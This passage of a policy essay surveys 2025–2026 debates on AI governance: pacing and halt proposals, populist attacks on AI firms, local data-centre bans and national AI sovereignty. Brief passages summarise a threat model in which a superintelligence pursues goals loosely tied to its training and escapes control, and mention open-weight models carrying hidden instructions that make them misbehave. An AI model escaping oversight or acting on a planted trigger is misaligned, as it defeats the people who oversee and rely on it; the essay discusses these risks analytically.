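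### Those who want a halt

All of these proposals would allow the most advanced AI to keep improving. The best-known attempt to pause that progress was an open letter from March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published it about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI company to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. None of the leading companies stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

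Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt with no fixed end. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, so its goals are a by-product of training rather than something the engineers wrote. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and left us with a taste for sweetness. We then invented sweeteners that contain no energy. A superintelligence might likewise want something only loosely related to what its makers rewarded, and it would have no reason to keep people alive while pursuing it. They propose a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. As a last resort, they would have countries bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

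Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Amodei about whether experience with today's AI will carry over to superintelligence. Amodei expects careful study to yield methods that work on stronger models. They reply that a method can succeed every time on an AI too weak to escape and then fail on the first one strong enough to do so, when nobody gets a second try. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make the risk very small. The complaint is fair, because Amodei's evidence shows only that researchers can learn from current models. But Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution is also incomplete, because engineers can inspect and correct an AI, if imperfectly, while evolution could not do this with a brain.

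On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Private plaintiffs generally have to show under those laws that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. The lawsuit also gives executives a reason to be less frank, since their public warnings may be used as evidence against them.

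### Who benefits from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms shape rules to protect themselves from rivals. This does happen. A $50 million audit is a nuisance to a company with billions in revenue but may put a new one out of business.

Amodei can reply that his law would not touch small companies far from the frontier. Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company seeking protection would want the opposite on both points. The plan's audits would most burden a challenger just reaching the frontier, while its ceiling on capability would most burden the leader, because everyone else can catch up while it waits.

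A shared ceiling could suit all the leading companies, however, if it let them spend less on outdoing one another. Competition law normally prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. If governments allow such an agreement, they should set its terms themselves.

The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to who is proposing the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position will find it easier to support rules it can tolerate. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, while Anthropic has accepted 14. This gap supports Karpf's case, and The Straits Times sees it as a sign of investor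 pressure.

Amodei argues that governments and outside evaluators should have the power to overrule AI companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei, too, warned against trusting technology companies to regulate themselves. His plan goes further than OpenAI's in letting testers stop a training run against the company's wishes. Congress may soon consider a similar plan, since Democrats take control of both houses in January and their leaders have called for an AI bill, though the White House may resist.

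### Rivals and delay

Axios compares the race between AI companies to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers while the other builds the dangerous model anyway, so each keeps racing whatever it expects the other to do.

The dilemma explains why Anthropic's wait is so short. It is also the best argument for a law, which would bind both companies at once. Parekh recalls that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's September proposal within hours. This is what one would expect from people who want to slow down but are afraid to go first, though endorsing a proposal does not commit them to acting on it. Embedded evaluators would help because each company could trust that the others were following the rules.

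Amodei also hopes that good practices will spread without a law. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that are easy to copy, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to accept a delay of several weeks when, by his account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over China at no more than six to twelve months, which limits how long they could slow down without an international agreement.

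Techno-optimists object that people will die waiting for cures. Pacing does less harm here than a halt, because hospitals and laboratories could go on using existing models. Under Amodei's speed limit they could use new ones too, since the wait would apply only to research on improving AI. But each generation after the first would still arrive later than it could have. A three-month delay in a better model may make little difference where promising drugs are already waiting for clinical trials, but where researchers have no promising drug, it could postpone a cure by the full three months, however long the trials take.

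Anthropic's pause on general releases has a more immediate drawback, because it keeps a finished model from people who could use it now. Amodei, who survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago, accepts such drawbacks because he thinks a year or two could prevent a catastrophe. His case is weakest if that time passes and researchers are no closer to controlling stronger models, and he has not proposed a test of their progress.

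## Populist opposition to AI companies

Several of the best-known supporters of pacing run AI companies. AI populists do not trust those executives to slow down, or to make other decisions about AI for the public. Some populists want a slowdown too, but their main complaint is that a few very rich people control the technology.

### A definition of populism

Most political scientists define populism as the belief that society is divided into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should express the people's general will. Cas Mudde explains this definition in *Populism in Europe* (2021). In his account, populists assume that ordinary people all share the same basic interests and that the elite has no legitimate interests. Journalists often use the term more broadly, for any politician who attacks the rich.

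The division between the people and the elite is moral, so money alone does not put anyone in the elite. Steve Bannon can therefore attack billionaires and stay loyal to Donald Trump, who is a billionaire himself. Mudde calls populism a "thin-centred" ideology because it leaves open what kind of society its supporters want. Most populists get their idea of a good society from another set of beliefs, often nationalism on the right and socialism on the left. His earlier article *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004) describes elitism and pluralism as the opposites of populism. Elitists want a superior minority to rule, while pluralists think society contains many groups with legitimate interests that have to compromise.

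### Hawley and Bannon

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has made the fullest right-wing case against AI companies. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he compared Silicon Valley's "tech barons" to Gilgamesh, the king in a Mesopotamian epic who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a snake. He accused them of transhumanism, the wish to overcome human limits through technology, and argued from the Bible that people should accept that they are mortal creatures. He also thinks transhumanists have no place for people who do physical work, such as farmers and construction workers.

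The charge of transhumanism fits Verdon, who wants intelligence to move into machines, better than Andreessen, who wants 50 billion humans. Hawley avoids this problem by claiming that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", which makes the charge impossible to disprove. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! mocked him for treating AI as "mostly a transhumanist plot".

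Hawley regards a job as a calling from God, and says a man without one cannot support a wife or children and so is not free. This argument does not depend on a conspiracy. He developed it in a June 2026 speech to American Compass, a conservative think tank. In the version published by First Things as *The American Covenant’s Answer to AI*, he credits the eight-hour day to the belief that a worker has "a family and a soul and a Sabbath". He calls a universal basic income a "hollow answer". Andreessen also opposes one, but he trusts the market to supply jobs. Hawley would stop companies from automating certain work, including driving trucks, dispensing medicine and arguing in court.

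Hawley welcomes technology that helps truck drivers, as long as it does not replace them. But if driverless trucks became much safer, reserving the job for people would lead to more deaths on the road. A driver who knew that only a law kept him in work might also not feel the dignity Hawley wants to protect.

Hawley's evidence is strongest on children, because the harm has already happened. He describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after months of confiding in ChatGPT, and internal guidelines at Meta that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors. He helped introduce the GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0.

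Bannon talks less about theology and more about class. In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, he predicts that the office jobs people usually do in their twenties will soon be gone. He admires the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He says "the oligarchs" invoke China so that the government will bail them out instead of breaking up their companies. AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns* quotes his view that AI could "crush the working class". He says, "This is not capitalism. This is corporatism and crony capitalism."

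Both men fit Mudde's definition well. Hawley claims that progressive intellectuals and corporate donors only pretend to be opponents, since they sit on the same boards and marry each other's children. He therefore treats them as a single elite, which he condemns more for its appetites than for its wealth. But he also wants to let people sue AI companies and to leave state legislatures free to regulate them. A strict populist would be warier of courts, because they can overrule a majority.

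### Sanders

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, is more concerned with who owns the machines. *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, from his office, quotes him as saying that a "handful of oligarchs" who rigged the economy now want to replace workers with "artificial labor". The report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, 2025), lists his proposed remedies.

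He would cut the working week to 32 hours with no loss of pay. Someone who now earns $1,000 for 40 hours would make $31.25 an hour instead of $25, so each hour of work would cost employers 25% more. They could afford this if workers also produced 25% more per hour. AI may achieve that in a software company, but hardly in a care home, where aides wash and dress people by hand.

Large companies would also have to give workers at least 20 per cent of their stock. This addresses how people who own no capital would share in the gains from AI, a question Verdon leaves open. But the stock would go to people who still have jobs. If an AI company with 5,000 employees put 500,000 people elsewhere out of work, only its own staff would get the shares. Sanders also proposes a "robot tax" on large corporations to fund help for workers harmed by AI.

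Sanders often talks like a populist, but most of his programme is social democracy. He wants workers to elect at least 45 per cent of the directors of large companies, and he wants to more than double union membership. These proposals count against calling him a populist in Mudde's sense. Shareholders could still elect most of the board, so the plan is based on the idea that owners and workers both have legitimate interests and should bargain. The University of Oslo similarly distinguishes socialists, who divide people by economic position, from populists, who divide them by moral worth.

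In September 2026, Sanders also proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* with Casar. It would forbid anyone to build superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that this puts Sanders on the side of people who fear an AI apocalypse, whom others accuse of hyping the industry's products.

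The bill's definition of superintelligence is too broad. It includes any AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which today's frontier models arguably do already, so the ban could outlaw products people use every day. In a press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders accuses Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of ignoring their promises to pause if AI became too dangerous. This accusation has become less fair to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both since held back some training.

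### The 97 million jobs

The staff report's best-known estimate is that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs, or about 60%, in ten years. The staff used ChatGPT, specifically OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, to rate whether machines could do each of 15,638 tasks fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all. The tasks came from a government database and covered 774 occupations. The staff averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks double, then converted the average into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation.

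To illustrate with invented scores, suppose an occupation has two core tasks, one that a machine could do fully (1) and one that it could not do at all (0), and a supplementary task that it could half do (0.5). The weighted average is

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.5.

An employer who automates half of everyone's tasks might keep all the staff and have them do more of the other half. Converting the score directly into job losses would instead count half the people in the occupation as losing their jobs. The method also ignores what the machines would cost and any new jobs that AI creates.

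The report's staff also seem to have counted the same workers twice. Their table shows 1.57 million home health aides (40 per cent) and 973,000 personal care aides (25 per cent) losing their jobs, and each figure implies a workforce of about 3.9 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one combined figure of about that size for the two occupations. Double counting would inflate the total by about a million or more.

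The staff concede that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and call their result one potential future. The result is better evidence of GPT-4.1's estimate of what machines might be able to do than of how many people will lose their jobs.

Hawley's numbers have similar problems. He said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", but Sanders's staff predict that 47 per cent of heavy-truck drivers will lose their jobs over ten years. Hawley also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 40 per cent of jobs are "exposed" to AI, but that figure includes jobs that AI could make more productive. Both he and Sanders's staff rely on Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. They distrust AI executives but accept their forecasts, even though executives have a commercial reason to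 make their products sound powerful.

### Where left and right part

On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that both called for stronger oversight of AI, and that the next day the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI. Both men think a few billionaires are making decisions that belong to the public, but *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) describes their policy proposals as far apart.

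Sanders wants unions to bargain over AI. Hawley praises Samuel Gompers, who led the early American labour movement, and thinks workers should have rights over AI in their companies, but he does not say whether unions would exercise those rights. Sanders would redistribute the profits from automation, while Hawley would rather prevent the job losses.

Bannon wants to protect American workers from foreign workers as well as from machines. OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025) describes his fight with Elon Musk over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled workers from abroad. Sanders has also criticised these visas, saying employers use them to pay less. But Sanders wants legal status for immigrants already in the country, while Bannon wants far fewer immigrants.

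They also disagree about China. Bannon thinks AI companies exploit fear of the Chinese Communist Party, but he still regards the party as an enemy. Sanders brought Chinese and American scientists together to discuss the dangers of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", Responsible Statecraft reports.

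These differences limit what the two sides could pass together. They can agree to protect children from chatbots while disagreeing about who should own companies, but that disagreement prevents them from agreeing on a robot tax. They united against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025.

### Academic critics

Some researchers share the complaint about concentrated power but are not populists. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares Andreessen's manifesto with texts from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute and from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR wants AI to be accountable to marginalised communities, and defends people's right to refuse harmful technology even when it works. DAIR's position is closer to pluralism than to populism, because it starts from the situations of different groups rather than from the will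 of a single people.

Populist critics of AI companies point to present harms such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. In 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who is Black, for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph. Courts can examine such cases without forecasting superintelligence. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, likewise focuses more on the people companies and governments use AI on than on what future models might do.

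The academic critics have better evidence than the populists because the harms these critics describe have already occurred. But evidence about existing systems cannot show that stronger ones will be safe, and the critics offer less to voters who fear losing their jobs in five years. Oldenburg and Papyshev add that some scholars in this tradition see harm as so built into AI that reform is futile. Their comparison uses only one text from each camp, so it is weak evidence of how common that attitude is.

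### Why data centres became the target

Data centres are a visible part of AI development, whereas few people have ever seen a frontier model being trained. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' objections to them, including their water and electricity use, the land they occupy and the noise of their cooling systems. Residents also have some power over data centres, because a town can refuse to rezone land for one even though it cannot regulate Anthropic's research.

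Hawley describes how the council in Festus, Missouri, a town of 12,000, approved a $6 billion data centre after residents had questioned it for hours and asked who would pay for the power. A week later, every council member up for re-election lost. He cites an estimate that data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and could use up to 12 per cent by 2028.

A data centre can raise its neighbours' bills even if it pays for all the electricity it uses. In many American wholesale markets, every generator receives the price charged by the most expensive one needed to meet demand. If power costs $40 per megawatt-hour and new demand brings in a plant that charges $50, the price rises to $50 for everybody.

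A data centre can also lower bills. Suppose a region's power lines cost $100 million a year to maintain and customers use a billion kilowatt-hours a year, so they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the lines. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours without needing new lines, and pays its share, the cost falls to 8 cents. The effect on bills therefore depends largely on whether the company pays for the new capacity it needs. Hawley would bar companies from building until they agreed to supply their own power and protect local water.

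In *‘Slow this thing down’*, Sanders has a more ambitious aim, calling for a moratorium on new data centres to "slow down the revolution". Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that he was the first member of Congress to back one, in late 2025, when most Democrats who were asked rejected the idea. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum were calling for pauses in their own states.

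### Maine and the November votes

Maine nearly became the first state to pause large data centres. In April 2026 its legislature passed a bill that would have stopped officials until November 2027 from issuing permits for data centres that use 20 megawatts or more, while a council studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She wrote to the legislature that a moratorium was "appropriate", but that she would have signed this one only if it had exempted a $550 million project in the town of Jay (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). The town's paper mill had closed in 2023, and the project was expected to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

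Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that the moratorium's supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override Governor Mills's veto. On the day of the veto, she also signed a law that excludes data centres from state tax incentives. In Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026), the campaigner Seth Berry calls her concern for the town of Jay "a pretext" and predicts that people will take up the fight "community by community". His prediction proved correct in November, when voters in Maine approved three local moratoriums and a partial ban.

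These were among 41 local measures on the ballot in ten states on 3 November. Voters favored restriction in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The table summarises the paper's counts.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
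| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Rejected |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

Only the Harwood result favoured the industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC as describing all 41 ballot measures as proposals to restrict data centre construction, but 13 of them would have allowed or endorsed it.

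This lopsided result comes from places that do not represent the whole country. Ohio had 21 of the measures, including four about separate plots in the town of Wilmington, and measures tend to reach the ballot where a dispute has already begun. Nine of the 40 restrictive results were on non-binding questions. An October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, is better evidence of wider opposition. It found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

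The votes also do not show that most people share the populists' view of AI companies. A resident who uses ChatGPT every day may still not want a noisy data center next door. Politicians have linked opposition to data centers with opposition to AI companies, however. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Ohio in November, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers".

### Does blocking them help?

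Critics object that a ban in one town only moves the data centre to another. Residents worried about noise or water would still get what they wanted, though the next town may be poorer and less able to resist. Relocation is a bigger problem for Sanders, because AI trained in Texas is just as capable as AI trained in Ohio. A national moratorium would prevent data centres from moving to another state but could send construction abroad. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the idea "idiocy" because he expects it would lead China to move faster.

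Sanders wants cooperation with China as well as a moratorium on new data centres. But even a worldwide moratorium would probably slow AI less than he hopes, because existing data centres would keep running and companies have recently found ways to get much more from the same computing power. Local bans may be more useful for bargaining, since a company that is running out of places to build has more reason to pay for its own electricity.

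Another objection is that workers miss out on jobs when data centres aren't built. The town of Jay, for example, wanted a data centre at its mill after earlier attempts to redevelop the site had failed. Construction unions often want the work too, which puts Sanders at odds with some of the organisations he hopes to strengthen. But each permanent job at Jay would require about $5.5 million of investment, so a town that gives up tax revenue to attract a data centre may get few lasting jobs in return. Mills's approach of exempting a project that the local community supports, while refusing state tax incentives, addresses this objection better than a uniform ban.

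Hostile language may also encourage violence. Populists describe their opponents as corrupt rather than mistaken, and Bannon has called Musk evil. People may have fewer scruples about attacking someone they see that way. The Luddites, whom Bannon admires, mostly broke machines, but in 1812 some of them murdered William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner. Populists can reply that their opponents also use inflammatory language, such as Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder.

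In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the law professor Nathaniel Persily says that many Americans' experience with technology over the past 20 years makes them doubt they will be among AI's winners. A gentler tone from AI companies would not remove that grievance. Unlike most Luddites, these Americans can vote, which gives them a peaceful way to object. If courts or legislatures overturn local bans, some of the bans' supporters may conclude that voting does not work.

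## AI sovereignty: national power and national independence

Like Senator Warner, advocates of AI sovereignty judge AI policy by its effect on the balance of power between countries. But their two goals, supremacy over other countries and independence from them, can conflict. If the whole world came to depend on American AI, Americans who want supremacy would have achieved it by defeating the goal of Europeans who want independence.

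### Aschenbrenner's case for supremacy

The fullest case for supremacy is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he predicts that AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, with enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million of them. He estimates that better methods already make the same computing power about three times as useful each year. Ten years at that rate would bring a 100,000-fold gain, which he thinks automated researchers could achieve in a year or less.

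He accepts that the need for chips to run experiments would limit how much a million times more research effort could speed up progress, but his argument requires only a tenfold speed-up. He thinks AIs could achieve this with the same chips by avoiding bugs, testing ideas on small models and predicting which experiments are worth running. The best objection he has heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to frontier models if extra research effort matters so much. If academics contribute little because they have too few chips, automated researchers might also spend much of their time waiting for chips.

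In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition fought the world's fourth-largest army with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner's reasoning is that AI scientists would fit decades of weapons research into a few years. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained soldiers to use them. He expects robots to speed up manufacturing, so his argument depends on rapid change in factories as well as in software.

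He also believes that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, for example by finding hidden submarines. An attack would have to succeed almost perfectly. If a country had ten submarines at sea and an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten would be only about 60 per cent. A single surviving submarine could destroy several cities, so a government far ahead in AI might still not dare to attack.

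Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly for safety. A country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could stop for six months to study a worrying model. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. He wants the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

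In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the American government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He doubts that start-ups can protect their models from Chinese spies, and he does not want a chief executive to command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon ever built. The companies could remain private and work for the government, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, while a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast and expects the government to start late and clumsily.

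### Engineers and the state

Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska make a case for American power that does not depend on superintelligence. Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses, and Zamiska works for him. Their book *The Technological Republic* (2025) argues that Silicon Valley grew out of work for the government and then wasted its talent on products such as photo-sharing apps. According to Review of Democracy's *America’s Discontent with Democracy* (2025), they believe that software will decide this century's conflicts, so engineers must rebuild their ties with the government, especially the military. UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025) quotes their view that the technology elite has an "obligation to participate in the defence of the nation". They complain that OpenAI at first banned military uses of its models but was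 happy to serve consumer goods companies.

But an engineer who accepts a duty to defend a democracy still has to decide what to build. They might write software for missile defence but refuse to help the government spy on its own citizens. This distinction is at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Karp and Zamiska also call for a new Manhattan Project for AI. The American Conservative replies that one is arguably under way, since Stargate's $500 billion price is more than ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the original. However, private investors are expected to pay for most of Stargate and will want a profit, so it is a poor example of engineers putting the nation first.

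### The American plan

Supremacy became official American policy in July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In his foreword, which Chiang reproduces, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in full from AGORA, would have the US government help American companies sell allies a complete package of chips, models, software, applications and standards. But the government would deny adversaries advanced chips, and might use features built into the chips to check which country they are in. Allies that supplied adversaries with what America was withholding could face tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods that other countries make with American technology.

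CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the plan's focus on exports as a break with the Biden administration, whose proposed worldwide rules on access to chips had angered allies. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) is more critical, because the plan offers other countries a choice only between American and Chinese AI. The plan's text supports this criticism, since it treats the possibility of allies becoming "dependent on foreign adversary technology" as a problem, but not their dependence on the United States.

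In the autumn of 2026 Trump became more willing to discuss AI's dangers, but he still judged safeguards by their effect on the race with China. In September, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under his intelligence director, Jay Clayton. Reuters reported in early November that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The task force is a small step towards the state involvement Aschenbrenner predicted, but far from a merger of the leading companies.

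### Freedom from dependence

In Europe, sovereignty usually means independence. Morris (2026), in *VET*, describes the goal as having models and data centres that are in EU countries and belong to them. The *EuroStack* report, which Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone published in February 2025, estimates that the EU gets more than 80 per cent of its digital technology from abroad. The report proposes investing about €300 billion over ten years in everything from raw materials to AI, and recommends that governments favour European suppliers.

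The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, from April 2025, concentrates on capacity. The Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. European companies do not make comparable chips, so Europe would own the computers but still need foreign suppliers to replace them.

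India has a smaller programme, with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. It gives researchers and start-ups cheap access to chips and supports models for Indian languages. In February 2026 India hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi included national sovereignty among his principles for AI. At the summit, the start-up Sarvam presented models it had trained on Nvidia chips with the programme's help.

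China's leaders want independence in hardware and software. According to the official account of a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI and for progress on advanced chips and basic software. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines, published that August, promote open-source AI and encourage universities to give students credit for contributing to it. Open models support independence because developers anywhere can improve them and no foreign government can take them away from China. They also get people abroad used to Chinese technology, so promoting them could help China pursue supremacy too.

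### The layers of dependence

A country can be independent in one part of AI and dependent in another. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the "G7+", the G7 democracies and their partners. The table uses the paper's ratings where they cover the same layer.

| Layer | How a country could lose access | Who leads, according to Goujon and colleagues |
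|---|---|---|
| Chips | A foreign government bans exports | G7+, dominant |
| Energy | Fuel or spare parts stop arriving | China |
| Data centres | A foreign cloud company closes accounts | G7+, dominant |
| Models | A developer withdraws access or stops releasing new versions | Level |
| Data | A foreign company holds the records | Not rated |
| Applications | A supplier withdraws a program people rely on | G7+, dominant |

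They also rate China as dominant in critical raw materials, so even a country with the best chip designers may need Chinese minerals.

Suppose a health ministry buys 1,000 Nvidia chips, puts them in a public data centre and uses an open-weight Chinese model to summarise patients' records. The records never leave the country. The ministry can adapt the model to local languages, decide who uses it, and keep its copy if the developer goes bankrupt or the Chinese government objects. If it rented access to a closed model instead, it could lose the service in minutes.

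But the ministry did not choose the model's training data. It can test for political bias or a hidden instruction that makes the model misbehave in certain circumstances, but cannot rule out either. It also cannot make the developer publish a better version. If open releases stopped, the ministry would fall further and further behind the frontier.

The ministry depends most on others for its chips. If America banned further sales and 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, about 770 would still work after five years. An embargo would therefore stop the ministry from expanding the service, but would not close it. With a lock like the one Buterin proposes for a soft pause, whoever controlled the signatures could also switch off chips the ministry had already bought.

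Chinese chips currently offer little protection. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes them as starting to run popular models, but Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot make enough for China.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Epoch AI, a research group, used satellite images to estimate how much computing power Huawei has at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof shows roughly how much power the building can use. Vapour above the cooling towers and traces of moving fans suggested which buildings were running. Cottier and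 Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

They conclude that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation. A 910C has about 76 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a common unit of comparison, so the total is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range would be about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

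Electricity explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the site's computers at 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives about 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. Horinger therefore has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, which means Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt.

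China could make up for inefficient chips by building more power stations. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes an enormous expansion of the country's electricity supply. But the extra electricity only helps if China has chips to use it. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028.

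In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected electricity and construction, rather than chips, to limit the largest AI data centres, and thought China might therefore outbuild America. His prediction has so far been wrong at Horinger. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's weakness in chips to American export controls, which supports the case for keeping those controls. But they also give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips.

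Two sites are too small a sample to compare two countries' computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* describes a site with far more electrical power than Horinger, although the Chinese developer Z.ai had switched on only part of it. China also rents computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These rented computers help China compete, but a foreign government could order their owners to stop serving Chinese customers.

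### What independence costs

Full independence would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. India's programme costs about $240 million a year, roughly one four-thousandth as much. Europe's five gigafactories, if filled with Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, would together have only about as much computing power as Colossus 2 had in November 2026. Smaller countries also risk wasting money by each training a mediocre model when they could download a better one.

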